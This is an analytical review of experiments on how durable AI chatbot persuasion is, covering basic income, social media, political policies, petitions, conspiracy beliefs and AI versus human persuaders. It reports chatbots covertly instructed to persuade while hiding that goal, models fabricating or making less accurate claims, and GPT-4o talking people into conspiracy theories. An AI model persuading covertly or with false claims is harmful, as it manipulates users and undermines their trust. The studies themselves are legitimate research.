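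The data therefore distinguish people who never saw an argument from people who saw one but whose beliefs barely changed. They can't show whether the second group thought too little or read too little, because nobody measured elaboration. Varying the quality of the arguments in the short mentions would help. Researchers could also show people the same 54 words outside the conversation and ask them to consider the text carefully. A much larger effect would suggest that the second group had thought too little, since the amount of text would be the same.

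### How long the effects lasted

The researchers also measured the two effects at different times. Participants gave their opinions immediately after the overt conversation, but some of the arguments made in passing were weeks old by the final survey. If the effects of those arguments had faded by then, the comparison would make them look weaker than they were at first.

Some of the results fit this explanation. The hidden instruction had an effect of 0.099 standard deviations among the 24% of respondents who had a conversation with an opening for basic income within 24 hours of the survey. The effect was 0.059 among those with an opening in the previous week and 0.034 in the whole sample. Adjusted for who had met an argument, the three effects were 0.14, 0.087 and 0.068.

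But people's own behaviour, rather than random assignment, put them in these groups. Those who discussed money or work just before the survey may have been more interested in basic income, or may have used the chatbot more throughout. Also, by one count, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 11% of the conversations that offered an opening, so many people in the 24-hour group had probably not read anything about it that day. Rapid fading would also not show that people had failed to elaborate, because in the experiment with imaginary products, statistics lost most of their effect in a day even though participants had drawn sensible conclusions from them.

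Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks after the first but cancelled it because the initial effect of the arguments in passing was so small. Nobody knows, therefore, how much of that effect lasted, or how much of the much larger effect from the overt conversation did.

They did follow up an earlier test on the same platform. In July, before the basic-income experiment began, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot. Each participant's chatbot was randomly given a hidden instruction either to argue that social media is good for mental health, using concrete reasons, examples and evidence, or to give a balanced account. The one-sided chatbot moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations relative to the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101, so 60% of the effect remained.

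The effect kept shrinking after that. It was 0.06 to 0.08 between five and eight weeks after the first measurement. At about nine weeks it was 0.027, or 16% of the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The table shows the combined score and three of the five questions, where positive numbers mean a more favourable view of social media. It puts all the surveys on one scale, which changes the first combined figure slightly.

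| Question | At once | Three weeks | Eight weeks | About nine weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five combined | 0.173 | 0.101 | 0.060 | 0.027 |
| Scientists agree that social media harms mental health | 0.187 | 0.082 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| Too much social media harms young people | 0.183 | 0.130 | 0.070 | 0.032 |
| Social media does more good than harm | 0.072 | 0.047 | −0.004 | 0.006 |

The initial effect was about five times as large as the effect of the passing arguments about basic income, although both came from hidden instructions. People may have paid more attention because social media was the subject of the conversation, but they presumably also read more about it, and the topics differ. After three weeks, 60% of the effect remained. This is consistent with careful thought but is not good evidence for it, because Chaiken's least motivated students kept a similar share for ten days.

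The figures are also imprecise. The margin of error is about 0.08, so the effect at three weeks could have been anywhere from 0.02 to 0.18. The researchers had not registered this test in advance, and fewer people answered the later surveys than the first.

The answers to individual questions are weak evidence that beliefs can outlast attitudes. After eight weeks, people who had talked to the one-sided chatbot were still less likely to believe that scientists agree social media is harmful, and the difference was 56% of its original size. The two groups no longer differed on the last question in the table, which is the closest to an overall evaluation. But that evaluation had initially changed so little that it is hard to estimate how much of the change lasted. The chatbot may have changed people's beliefs about the science without much changing whether they approved of social media.

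## Political chatbots told to inform, tell stories or stir emotion

Velez and colleagues did not test a version of their social media chatbot that relied on stories or emotion, so their follow-up cannot show whether another kind of message would have had a longer-lasting effect. Other researchers have compared types of appeal by randomly assigning strategies to political chatbots. All of them studied directed persuasion, and only some measured opinions again later.

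### Eight ways to argue for a policy

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest comparisons. In three experiments, UK adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. The experiments collected 76,977 responses from about 42,000 people. The conversations covered 707 political positions, such as cutting UK carbon emissions to net zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. The researchers told the models to persuade participants without revealing that goal. Participants rated their support from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group chatted about non-political topics, such as cats or dogs.

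In each conversation the model followed one of eight prompts. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as it could and raised support by 8.34 points relative to the control group. The table shows how much better or worse the other prompts did, averaged over the three experiments. The last column gives the number of checkable factual claims per conversation in the third experiment.

| Strategy | Instruction to the model | Effect relative to the basic prompt | Claims |
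|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present new facts, studies and expert opinions | +2.29 points | 21.8 |
| Combined | Choose freely among all the strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Mix techniques from UK parliamentary debates | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree, especially similar ones | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | Tell emotional stories about individuals | −0.02 | 6.9 |
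| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | – | 4.3 |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the person's moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views before arguing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

Information was the most persuasive strategy, with a total effect of 10.60 points, 27% more than the basic prompt. Storytelling made no detectable difference, and deep canvassing did worse than giving the model no strategy. This is almost the reverse of Kalla and Broockman's door-to-door result, where arguments alone had no detectable effect and conversations that included stories did.

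The chatbots may have been at a disadvantage when telling stories. They were instructed to describe someone they had recently spoken to online, so they presumably had to invent these people, and participants knew they might be talking to an AI. Deep canvassing also took up part of a short conversation with questions. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the results show only how well these strategies work when language models carry them out.

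The prompts also don't cleanly separate types of appeal. The storytelling prompt called for relevant facts within the stories, and the information prompt called for expert opinions, which the elaboration likelihood model usually treats as a peripheral cue. The chatbots seem to have followed their instructions. When GPT-4o graded 1,000 of the conversations, those under each prompt scored highest on that prompt's strategy, although no human checked the grades.

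### Facts as arguments and facts as cues

Strategies that produced more factual claims tended to persuade better, by about 0.30 points per additional claim. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that information is a key mechanism of AI persuasion, and cite the elaboration likelihood model as a theory in which substantive information can be especially persuasive. But a conversation with 22 factual claims could persuade by either the central or the peripheral route, because people can treat the number of arguments as a cue without weighing each one.

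The norms strategy provides some evidence that participants weren't just impressed by the number of claims. In the third experiment, norms conversations contained nearly three times as many claims as those under the basic prompt, but were slightly less persuasive (by 0.91 points, p = 0.049). Debate conversations contained only a few more claims than norms conversations, but were 1.16 points more persuasive than those under the basic prompt. Many of the norms claims were presumably about how many people agreed with the position, so the subject of the claims seems to have mattered. But the two prompts also differed in other ways, so this is only a hint that people considered the content.

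Another result suggests that persuasion depended on more than the number of claims. In the second experiment, the researchers trained a separate model to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the chatbot generated 12 possible replies and sent the one this model scored highest. For two open-weight Llama models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would explain about 0.35 points, or 15% of the improvement.

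The extra information was also less accurate. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of two professionals, rated 81% of all claims as more accurate than inaccurate. That share fell from 78% under the other prompts to 62% under the information prompt for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, and from 73% to 45% for Grok-3.

People can think carefully about a false claim and still believe it if they have no way to check it, so this loss of accuracy doesn't by itself show that participants failed to think. A comparison of how well false and true claims persuaded would be more informative. The researchers told one model to fabricate information, which did not make it significantly more or less persuasive. But its accuracy was only 2.5 percentage points lower than with the ordinary information prompt, so the two versions were too similar in accuracy for a good test.

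A comparison across all the conditions in the third experiment is more suggestive. Each additional accurate claim was associated with an estimated 0.31 more points of persuasion, compared with about 0.01 for each additional inaccurate claim. Participants may have noticed or distrusted many of the false claims, which would be a sign of elaboration. However, the chatbots that made more false claims may have been less persuasive for other reasons. A better test would vary argument quality. The chatbots could make the same number of claims in every conversation, some of them strong reasons for the policy and some weak ones.

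The information prompt is probably an extreme case for incidental persuasion. Poungpeth and colleagues found explicit evidence in fewer than one in five ordinary answers, which suggests that everyday conversations contain far fewer facts than these did.

### What remained after a month

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the first experiment again a month later. Some had talked to GPT-4o about one of ten issues, and others had only read a 200-word persuasive message from it on the same issues. A second round of conversations covered a much wider range of issues.

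| What participants received | Immediate effect | Effect after a month | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, ten issues | 8.80 points | 3.17 points | 36% |
| Written message, ten issues | 6.05 points | 3.00 points | 50% |
| Conversation, many issues | 8.99 points | 3.75 points | 42% |

These effects are large enough to matter politically even after a month. But the conversation's advantage of almost 3 points over the short text, shown in the first two rows, had practically disappeared by then, a statistically significant decline (p = 0.019). This is hard to reconcile with the elaboration likelihood model. Answering a chatbot's arguments seems to require more thought than reading a short text, so the model would predict a longer-lasting effect from the conversation.

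The conversations may have produced some extra change in belief that was bound to fade. Participants who had just spent nine minutes with a courteous chatbot might have moved their ratings towards its position partly out of politeness. They had probably also seen more facts than the people who read 200 words, and in Graeber and colleagues' experiments, similar pieces of information made one another harder to remember. Under either explanation, the part of the change that came from more careful thought could have lasted equally well in both groups.

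The result is not a refutation, since nobody knows whether the conversations produced more elaboration. The conversations also used all eight strategies, while the written message used none in particular. And the message's effect after a month is uncertain and could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 4.5 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues report the effect of each strategy immediately after the conversation, but the one-month results only for all the strategies together. The ranking in the first table therefore can't show whether information changes opinions more durably than stories do, which would be the most useful comparison. Hypothetical retention rates can illustrate how much this matters, starting from the immediate effects of 10.6 points for information and about 8.3 for storytelling.

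| Hypothetical retention | Information after a month | Storytelling after a month |
|---|---|---|
| 40% for both | 4.2 points | 3.3 points |
| 50% for information, 30% for stories | 5.3 points | 2.5 points |
| 27% for information, 68% for stories | 2.9 points | 5.6 points |

The elaboration likelihood model predicts a result like the second row if information made people think more. The third row uses the rates that Graeber and colleagues found for imaginary products after a day, and it would reverse the ranking. The data to choose between these possibilities should already exist, because the researchers randomly assigned the strategies to the people they contacted again a month later. The second round of conversations involved many thousands of people, which is probably enough to reveal differences of this size.

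Persuasion appears to have faded at a similar overall rate in experiments on elections. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested short chatbot conversations about the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. In the election experiments, each chatbot argued for one of the two leading candidates. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

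Facts and evidence, such as arguments about policy, were more persuasive than arguments about the candidates' personalities, according to Nature Asia (2025). This supports the idea that information is more persuasive than other appeals immediately after a conversation, but the two kinds of argument differ in subject as well as in type of appeal. A chatbot could use evidence to argue that a candidate is dishonest, or tell a moving story about a candidate's health policy. The figure of a third, like Hackenburg and colleagues' results, covers the conversations as a whole, so it does not show whether the effects of the factual arguments lasted longer.

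Nature Asia also notes that these participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. According to the elaboration likelihood model, that should make any change in their opinions last longer. Yet the share of the change that remained was about the same as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, where the chatbots concealed their goal. The comparison is rough, because changes in opinion about candidates and policies may fade at different rates, but it doesn't suggest that a warning makes AI persuasion last much longer.

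### Trying to make people think by talking to them

If conversations differ from written messages in several ways, it is hard to tell how much of their effect comes from elaboration. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate elaboration's contribution in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. In two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, GPT-4 argued against participants' opinions on immigration or on teachers' political views in the classroom. Some participants received a single message, either generic or adapted to their background. Others had a six-turn conversation, which the researchers expected to increase elaboration.

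In one kind of conversation, GPT-4 argued directly for the opposing position. In the other, it used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique in which people explore their own reasons for changing. It offered no new arguments in these interviews and responded to whatever participants raised.

Most of the approaches moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Direct conversations did not work significantly better than the generic message. Motivational interviewing tended to work worst and had no significant effect on attitudes to immigration. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about two points. Argyle and colleagues suggest that theories of elaboration may need revision, although they caution against reading too much into the results.

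That conclusion requires the conversations to have increased elaboration, and their checks don't establish this. They showed that GPT-4 wrote different text under each approach and that one-sentence summaries of its main arguments were similar across approaches. Both checks examined what GPT-4 wrote, not how much participants thought about it. A participant could have typed brief replies without thinking much about the arguments, and someone who received a single message could have considered it carefully. Similar summaries also don't guarantee equally good arguments, since a case with one good reason might have the same summary as a case with six.

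More elaboration would not necessarily have made the chatbots more persuasive, because these participants initially disagreed with the position being promoted. A conversation may have given them time to think of objections as well as to appreciate the arguments, and the two effects may have cancelled out. Motivational interviewing is especially vulnerable to this, because someone asked to discuss immigration without being given new information will probably repeat the reasons for their existing opinion.

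Argyle and colleagues could have tested whether conversation increased elaboration by varying argument quality. If it did, the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments should have been wider in conversations than in single messages. They compared attitudes only before and after one short session, so they could not tell how long the changes lasted. Their results are good evidence that a brief exchange with GPT-4 was not much more persuasive than a single message, but they provide little evidence about elaboration.

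Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, found conversations with GPT-4o 41% more persuasive than its written messages. Their conversations lasted longer, which could explain the difference. If so, participants may have needed time to read more arguments, think about them or warm to the chatbot.

### From opinions to signatures

The elaboration likelihood model also predicts that attitudes based on careful thought will influence behaviour more. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour directly. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, chatbots tried to get them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address and submitted the form.

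The chatbots raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation about a neutral topic. In the first experiment, participants also gave about £0.08 more of a bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition. These actions require fairly little commitment, and the researchers were paying people to take part, but signing or donating is a bigger step than ticking a box on an opinion scale.

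The second experiment compared eight strategies. They included stirring emotion, asking people to imagine regretting inaction, helping them plan exactly how they would act, and building up from small commitments to larger ones. The chatbots could also explain the issue, using the information prompt from the earlier research, or explain how much difference a signature would make.

| Strategy | Effect on signing |
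|---|---|
| All strategies combined | +23.7 points |
| Planning how to act | +21.2 |
| Building up commitment | +20.6 |
| Information about the issue | +16.2 |

The other four strategies, including the emotional one, fell between the last two rows. Information was therefore the weakest strategy for getting signatures, although it was among the best for increasing support for the petition. But every strategy worked, and the 7.5-point gap between the best and worst is modest next to their average effect. The experiment gives a campaign some reason to combine strategies, but much less reason to think emotion is far better than information at getting people to act.

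How much people learned also seemed to matter for attitudes but not for signatures. In the first experiment, conditions in which participants said they had learned more had larger effects on support (a correlation of 0.87), but not on signing (−0.15). The correlations were almost the same in the second experiment. However, people can learn an argument without thinking it through, so saying they learned a lot doesn't show that they elaborated.

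### Why average effects don't show what guides a person's behaviour

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found no evidence that strategies with larger effects on attitudes had larger effects on behaviour. The correlation between effects on support and on signing was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second. These correlations compare groups, so they do not directly test a theory about how attitudes guide individuals' actions.

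The two can differ. Suppose, for example, that 100 people talk to a chatbot that gives information and another 100 talk to one that helps them plan.

| Invented example | People who support the petition | Supporters who sign | Non-supporters who sign | Total signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 60 | 24 (40%) | 2 (5%) | 26 |
| Planning | 50 | 25 (50%) | 1 (2%) | 26 |

Providing information wins more supporters than planning does, but no more signatures, because planning gets more of the existing supporters to sign. In both groups, supporters are many times more likely to sign than non-supporters, but a comparison of the two strategies alone would miss this connection between attitudes and behaviour.

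Something like this appears to have happened in the real experiments. The chatbots affected attitudes mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, and affected signing mainly among those who had. A person who moves from strong to mild opposition has changed their attitude but still has no reason to sign. Someone who already agreed may need only the opportunity and some encouragement, and their signature could still depend on an attitude they had thought through long before the conversation.

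The correlations are also very uncertain because they rest on few conditions. With eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The results are a good reason not to assume that the strategy that changes survey opinions most will also get the most people to act, but they are much weaker evidence that the two kinds of effect are unrelated.

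These participants could sign immediately after the conversation, when the petition was fresh in their minds, so how easily their attitudes would come to mind later made little difference. To test the model's prediction about behaviour, researchers could offer a second petition on the same subject a month later, without mentioning the chatbot, and compare people whose support had increased equally but who had thought about the arguments to different degrees. If the prediction is right, those who had thought more would be more likely to sign.

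## Conversations that weakened conspiracy beliefs for two months

The political conversations lost more than half of their average effect within about a month, but the effect of conversations about conspiracy theories seems to have lasted much longer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) reported that a short exchange with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and that the change was still there two months later. They consider this consistent with the central route, which would make it the best support so far for applying the elaboration likelihood model to AI.

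### Answering each person's own evidence

In the first of two experiments, American adults described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had led them to believe it. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in one sentence, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that the sentence was true. The researchers excluded people who rated it below 50, and the rest gave an average rating of about 84.

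For 60% of participants, the chatbot then argued against the theory. It had each person's rating and written reasons, so it could respond to the specific evidence they had cited for, say, a second gunman in the Kennedy assassination. The other 40% discussed a neutral subject with it, such as firefighters or the American medical system. The conversations had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The researchers had told the model to persuade them, so its arguments were deliberate rather than incidental.

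People who discussed their theory lowered their ratings by 16.8 points more than the control group did, and 27.4% of them ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The reduction was 12.3 points in the second experiment, but only the first included follow-up surveys.

Costello and colleagues tested durability mainly by checking whether beliefs changed further in the group that had discussed their theories. That group's average rating fell by about 17.9 points during the conversation, changed by only 0.6 points over the next ten days, and was practically the same after two months as right after the conversation. The researchers also asked about 15 well-known conspiracy theories that participants had not necessarily discussed. The table gives retention for both kinds of belief, calculated from the published figures.

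| Belief | Immediate fall | Fall after two months | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The theory discussed, treated group only | 17.9 points | 17.9 points | about 100% |
| Other theories, treated group only | 3.1 points | 2.5 points | 81% |
| Other theories the person had believed, relative to the control group | 6.1 points | 5.3 points | 88% |

Given the margin of error, the first figure could be between about 87% and 113%. It also leaves out the control group, so it isn't quite retention in the usual sense. People who qualify for a study by giving a high rating tend to give a somewhat lower one next time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. This seems to have happened in the control group, whose ratings of the other theories they had believed fell by 3.3 points straight after a chat about something irrelevant. If the control group's belief in their chosen theories had dropped by a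 further 3 points over two months, the remaining effect would be 13.8 points and retention 82%.

About 16% of the treated group missed the ten-day survey, and 32% missed the two-month survey. Those who stayed had started with similar beliefs to those who left, but people whose minds had changed may still have been more willing to return. Even if everyone who missed the two-month survey had gone back to their original belief, retention would be about 68%, assuming everyone else kept the whole change. That is still well above the figures for political conversations after one month.

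The published figures contain some errors. In 2026 the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern, a notice that it is evaluating problems with a paper. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding mistake had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. That September the researchers released a corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Its main analyses cover 2,044 people instead of the 2,190 in the original abstract, and still show a reduction in belief of about 20% that lasts two months. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The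 main finding therefore looks secure, although the exact retention figures may change a little.

### Which part of the conversation mattered

A conversation of this kind contains evidence, but also personal attention, politeness and a lot of text. *Just the facts* reports an experiment that tried to separate their effects by assigning 1,297 people to conversations with GPT-4 that varied in eight ways. Most of the variations made little difference, but GPT-4 was much less effective when it had to persuade people without factual counterevidence.

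This is good evidence that friendliness alone did not change people's minds. In *How AI Talks People Out of Conspiracy Theories*, David Rand, one of the researchers, told The Wall Street Journal that an affirming chatbot had worked no better than a neutral one in experiments his team had yet to write up. He said a condescending one did somewhat worse when people knew it was an AI. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the chatbot still reduced conspiracy beliefs when researchers presented it as a human.

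Facts may not be enough either if they don't address what a particular person believes. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Some Democrats thought the attempt was faked, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. Talking to a language model reduced such beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations compared with control conditions, one of which was reading about the attempt in a fact sheet, which could not answer a reader's objections.

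The version without counterevidence, however, had fewer reasons as well as worse ones, so it did not test argument quality alone. Someone impressed by the amount of evidence would also have found it less persuasive. A better test would keep the number of facts the same and vary only whether they answered the participant's own evidence.

The second of the original experiments provides a rough substitute. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo rate how plausible each theory was. Belief fell by 16.3 points for the least plausible theories and by 5.5 points for a group of fairly plausible ones, though the smaller drop was not statistically significant. Belief did not fall for the few theories that were true, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme of mind-control experiments. Participants may have noticed when the chatbot had a weak case. But the researchers did not randomly assign participants to believe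 plausible or implausible theories, and the chatbot may have argued less forcefully against theories that its training data supported.

### How much participants thought

The design gave participants more reason to elaborate than a typical political survey does. They chose a subject they had opinions about and had to write down their reasons before the chatbot responded. Recalling those reasons and comparing them with the chatbot's answers is close to what Petty and Cacioppo mean by elaboration.

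Costello and colleagues offer two further pieces of evidence that participants thought carefully about the arguments. First, GPT-4 judged that 83% of the conversations made extensive use of evidence-based alternative explanations, whereas rapport-building was usually only moderate. As with the audit of everyday answers, these labels describe the messages, not how people processed them, and the researchers did not check them against human ratings. Second, the effect persisted, which they say suggests that participants "seriously considered and internalized" the arguments. But if they infer elaboration from persistence, they cannot also use that persistence to test whether elaboration makes change last.

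Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* describes a preprint in which people who felt persuaded mostly credited the chatbot's rational, evidence-focused approach. Their accounts are only weak evidence of central-route persuasion, because people don't always know what changed their minds and would probably rather credit good evidence than a confident tone.

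Some of the differences between participants are harder to explain as open-minded scrutiny. The conversation lowered belief by only 5.8 points among people who called their theory extremely important to their worldview, less than half the average reduction. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 of the chatbot's sampled claims as true, so careful, unbiased readers should have found its case fairly strong. Those with the most at stake may have thought hard but mainly of objections, like the heavy drinkers who argue against a health warning. Alternatively, a theory central to someone's outlook may matter to them in a different way from an exam they might have to take, and may not make them examine the arguments more.

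Participants who trusted generative AI more also changed their beliefs more. They may have accepted the chatbot's conclusions because they considered it reliable, which would be the peripheral route. But even someone who thinks carefully about every step has to decide whether to trust the premises, because hardly anyone can check a claim about ballistics or the melting point of steel during an eight-minute conversation.

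The transcripts show both kinds of response. Brown, Wardle and Scales analysed them in 2026 and describe some of the results in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026). Resistance was especially prominent among the people most invested in their theories. One participant objected that they were "not as quick to trust official government sources", which is a comment on the quality of the evidence, fair or not. Another, who wrote "I can't argue with a computer", was rejecting the speaker and had perhaps stopped considering the arguments.

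Wardle and colleagues call some of this resistance "negative anthropomorphism", in which users attribute human failings to the chatbot and dismiss it for them. One participant thought it believed anything it was told, and another thought it saw everything as "sunshine and rainbows". The elaboration likelihood model can account for distrust of a speaker, but people usually suspect a human persuader of dishonesty or self-interest. These participants thought the chatbot was naive, so its lack of an obvious motive would not have reassured them.

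The analysis also found that the chatbot often used motivational interviewing techniques, such as open questions, affirmations and summaries of what the person had said, although its instructions did not mention them. Argyle and colleagues tried motivational interviewing without new arguments, and it tended to be the least persuasive of their approaches. The conspiracy conversations combined similar techniques with evidence. This contrast is another hint that the evidence was essential, though the two studies differ too much for a firm comparison.

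*Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) examined conversations on a public website that the researchers set up for the same chatbot. Most of the chatbot's messages were over 400 words long, while most users' messages were under 50. Users often wrote only "ok" or "im not convinced", and their last messages were especially short. After the conversation, 61% were less certain of their theory, 23% had not changed and 17% were more certain. There was no control group and some visitors were probably joking, so the chatbot did not necessarily push all of the 17% further into a conspiracy theory. How much people write is a poor measure of how much they think, but it gives some sense of their engagement, and the short replies are a reason to doubt that everyone worked through a long list of counterarguments.

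Dollman also tried the chatbot and found it most convincing when asked for its single best piece of evidence against the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Its long, general replies had apparently made that evidence hard to notice.

### Talking people into conspiracy theories

Even if participants did elaborate, a lasting belief is not necessarily accurate. In experiments published in 2026, Costello and another group of colleagues instructed GPT-4o to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory in conversations with people who were unsure about it. The model was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it. Telling it to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theories.

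People may give up false beliefs because they respond to good evidence. This optimistic reading of the earlier study may be right, but the result complicates it, because people can also accept false evidence after thinking carefully about it. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that the resulting belief will last as long as a true one.

Accuracy could still affect how long a belief lasts, because people may look for more information after the conversation. Someone who looks up a conspiracy theory about the moon landing will find evidence against it, whether a chatbot talked them out of the theory or into it. If people check what they have been told, false beliefs should fade faster than true ones, even when the conversations made people think equally hard. Researchers could test this by following people persuaded in each direction for two months and recording whether they looked for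 more information.

### Why these effects lasted when political ones faded

Later information may partly explain the difference from politics. Supporters of a policy keep hearing from its opponents, and the news gives them new reasons to reconsider. Few people hear new arguments about Princess Diana's death in an ordinary month. This explanation works less well for theories about the 2020 election or COVID-19, which remained in the news. Conversations about those subjects initially reduced belief by 10.6 and 11.8 points. Comparing how long these reductions lasted with how long they lasted for older theories would show whether continuing public argument makes the effects fade.

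The studies also measured different things. Whether the US government staged the moon landings is a factual question, whereas support for a carbon target depends partly on how much someone is willing to pay for it. Learning that their main evidence for a conspiracy theory is wrong takes away a person's reason for believing it, while a new fact in favour of a policy adds one reason among many, which the person may forget. The social media experiment by Velez and colleagues also gave weak evidence that beliefs can outlast attitudes.

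A lasting effect may not require factual rebuttal, however. In another study, reflective dialogue increased people's intellectual humility, their willingness to recognise that they might be wrong, and the gains had not faded after 14 days. Intellectual humility is a general disposition rather than a belief about one event. The result fits the idea that changes last when people are encouraged to think, but two weeks is a short test, since most of the social media chatbot's effect lasted three weeks before it faded.

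The follow-up procedure could also have helped the change last. Participants rated the same one-sentence summary of their own theory each time, for the same researchers. They may have remembered explaining in writing why they believed it and then lowering their rating, and wanted to appear consistent. An apparently unrelated survey, like those Kalla and Broockman used, could avoid this by including the theory among many other questions.

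Any of these differences could make an effect last, and none of them involves how much people thought during the conversation. To find out whether elaboration contributes, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the theory, the evidence and the follow-up the same. They could ask some participants to explain after each reply how it affected their original reasons, give others a distracting task while they read, and compare how much of the belief change remained in each group.

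## AI against expert human persuaders, followed up for up to ten months

The conspiracy study followed people for two months. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) surveyed people again five to ten months after they had discussed politics with an AI or a human persuader, so we can also compare how long the two kinds of influence last.

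### Debaters, canvassers and a tournament

In the first three of four experiments, people recruited online had a text conversation about one of ten UK policies, such as raising the state pension age. They rated their support from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. The persuader was either a human or one of six language models, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral subject.

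The researchers recruited three groups of skilled human persuaders. The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who competed in a four-round persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies for everyone and were paid for about eight hours of research on them. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performers in each group could win up to £1,000.

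Most of the debaters later returned and spent about eight hours using a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what that AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Persuader | Number of people | Effect relative to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 |
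| Debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | – | 12.9 |

The coaching may not have helped, since the debaters' improvement could have been due to chance. The researchers also estimated the effectiveness of 275 individual laypeople and debaters, and none scored higher than the AI average.

All the models were prompted to persuade people with information, the strategy that had worked best in the earlier comparison of eight. Their arguments were therefore particularly heavy on facts.

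### Limiting the AI to human speed

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, whereas the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore tested a version of the AI that wrote about 51 words per reply and took about 92 seconds. The unrestricted AI had an estimated advantage of 4.1 points over the coached debaters, but the restricted version's was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

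The limit cut checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by 6 or 7. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage came mainly from supplying more information.

This is a convincing explanation of why the AI won, but it is weaker evidence of how participants processed the information. The limit changed both the length and the speed of the messages. The slower AI may have been less persuasive partly because participants who waited a minute and a half for each reply had more time to think of objections. Testing an AI that sent long messages slowly would separate the two effects.

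The number of claims also can't be the whole explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies that they made between four and five after coaching. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims or connected them better to what the other person had said. They were also at a disadvantage against the unrestricted AI, because the interface didn't let them paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied.

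### What remained after five to ten months

In September 2026, the researchers invited all participants to a follow-up survey, and 2,782 people responded. About ten months had typically passed since the first two experiments and about five since the third. Participants answered the same questions about each policy they had discussed.

| | Immediate effect | Remaining effect (95% interval) | Retention |
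|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) | 15% |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |
| Difference | 5.6 points | 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4) | 27% |

The share of the effect that remained seems to have been three times as large for the AI as for the humans, but the remaining effects are too small for a reliable comparison. Dividing the ends of each interval by the immediate effect gives a retention of 3% to 26% for the AI and −15% to 26% for the humans. (A negative figure would mean that people ended up slightly further from the persuader's position than the control group.) A remaining effect of 1.1 points would have matched the AI's 15%, and that is well within the humans' interval, so the true shares could be equal, or the humans' could be larger.

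The difference between the two remaining effects is better established. Both are measured against the same control group, so if that group's average was too high or too low by chance, both effects would be wrong by the same amount. That error cancels when the AI and human groups are compared directly. People who had talked to the AI were therefore probably still a little closer to its position months later than those who had talked to a human.

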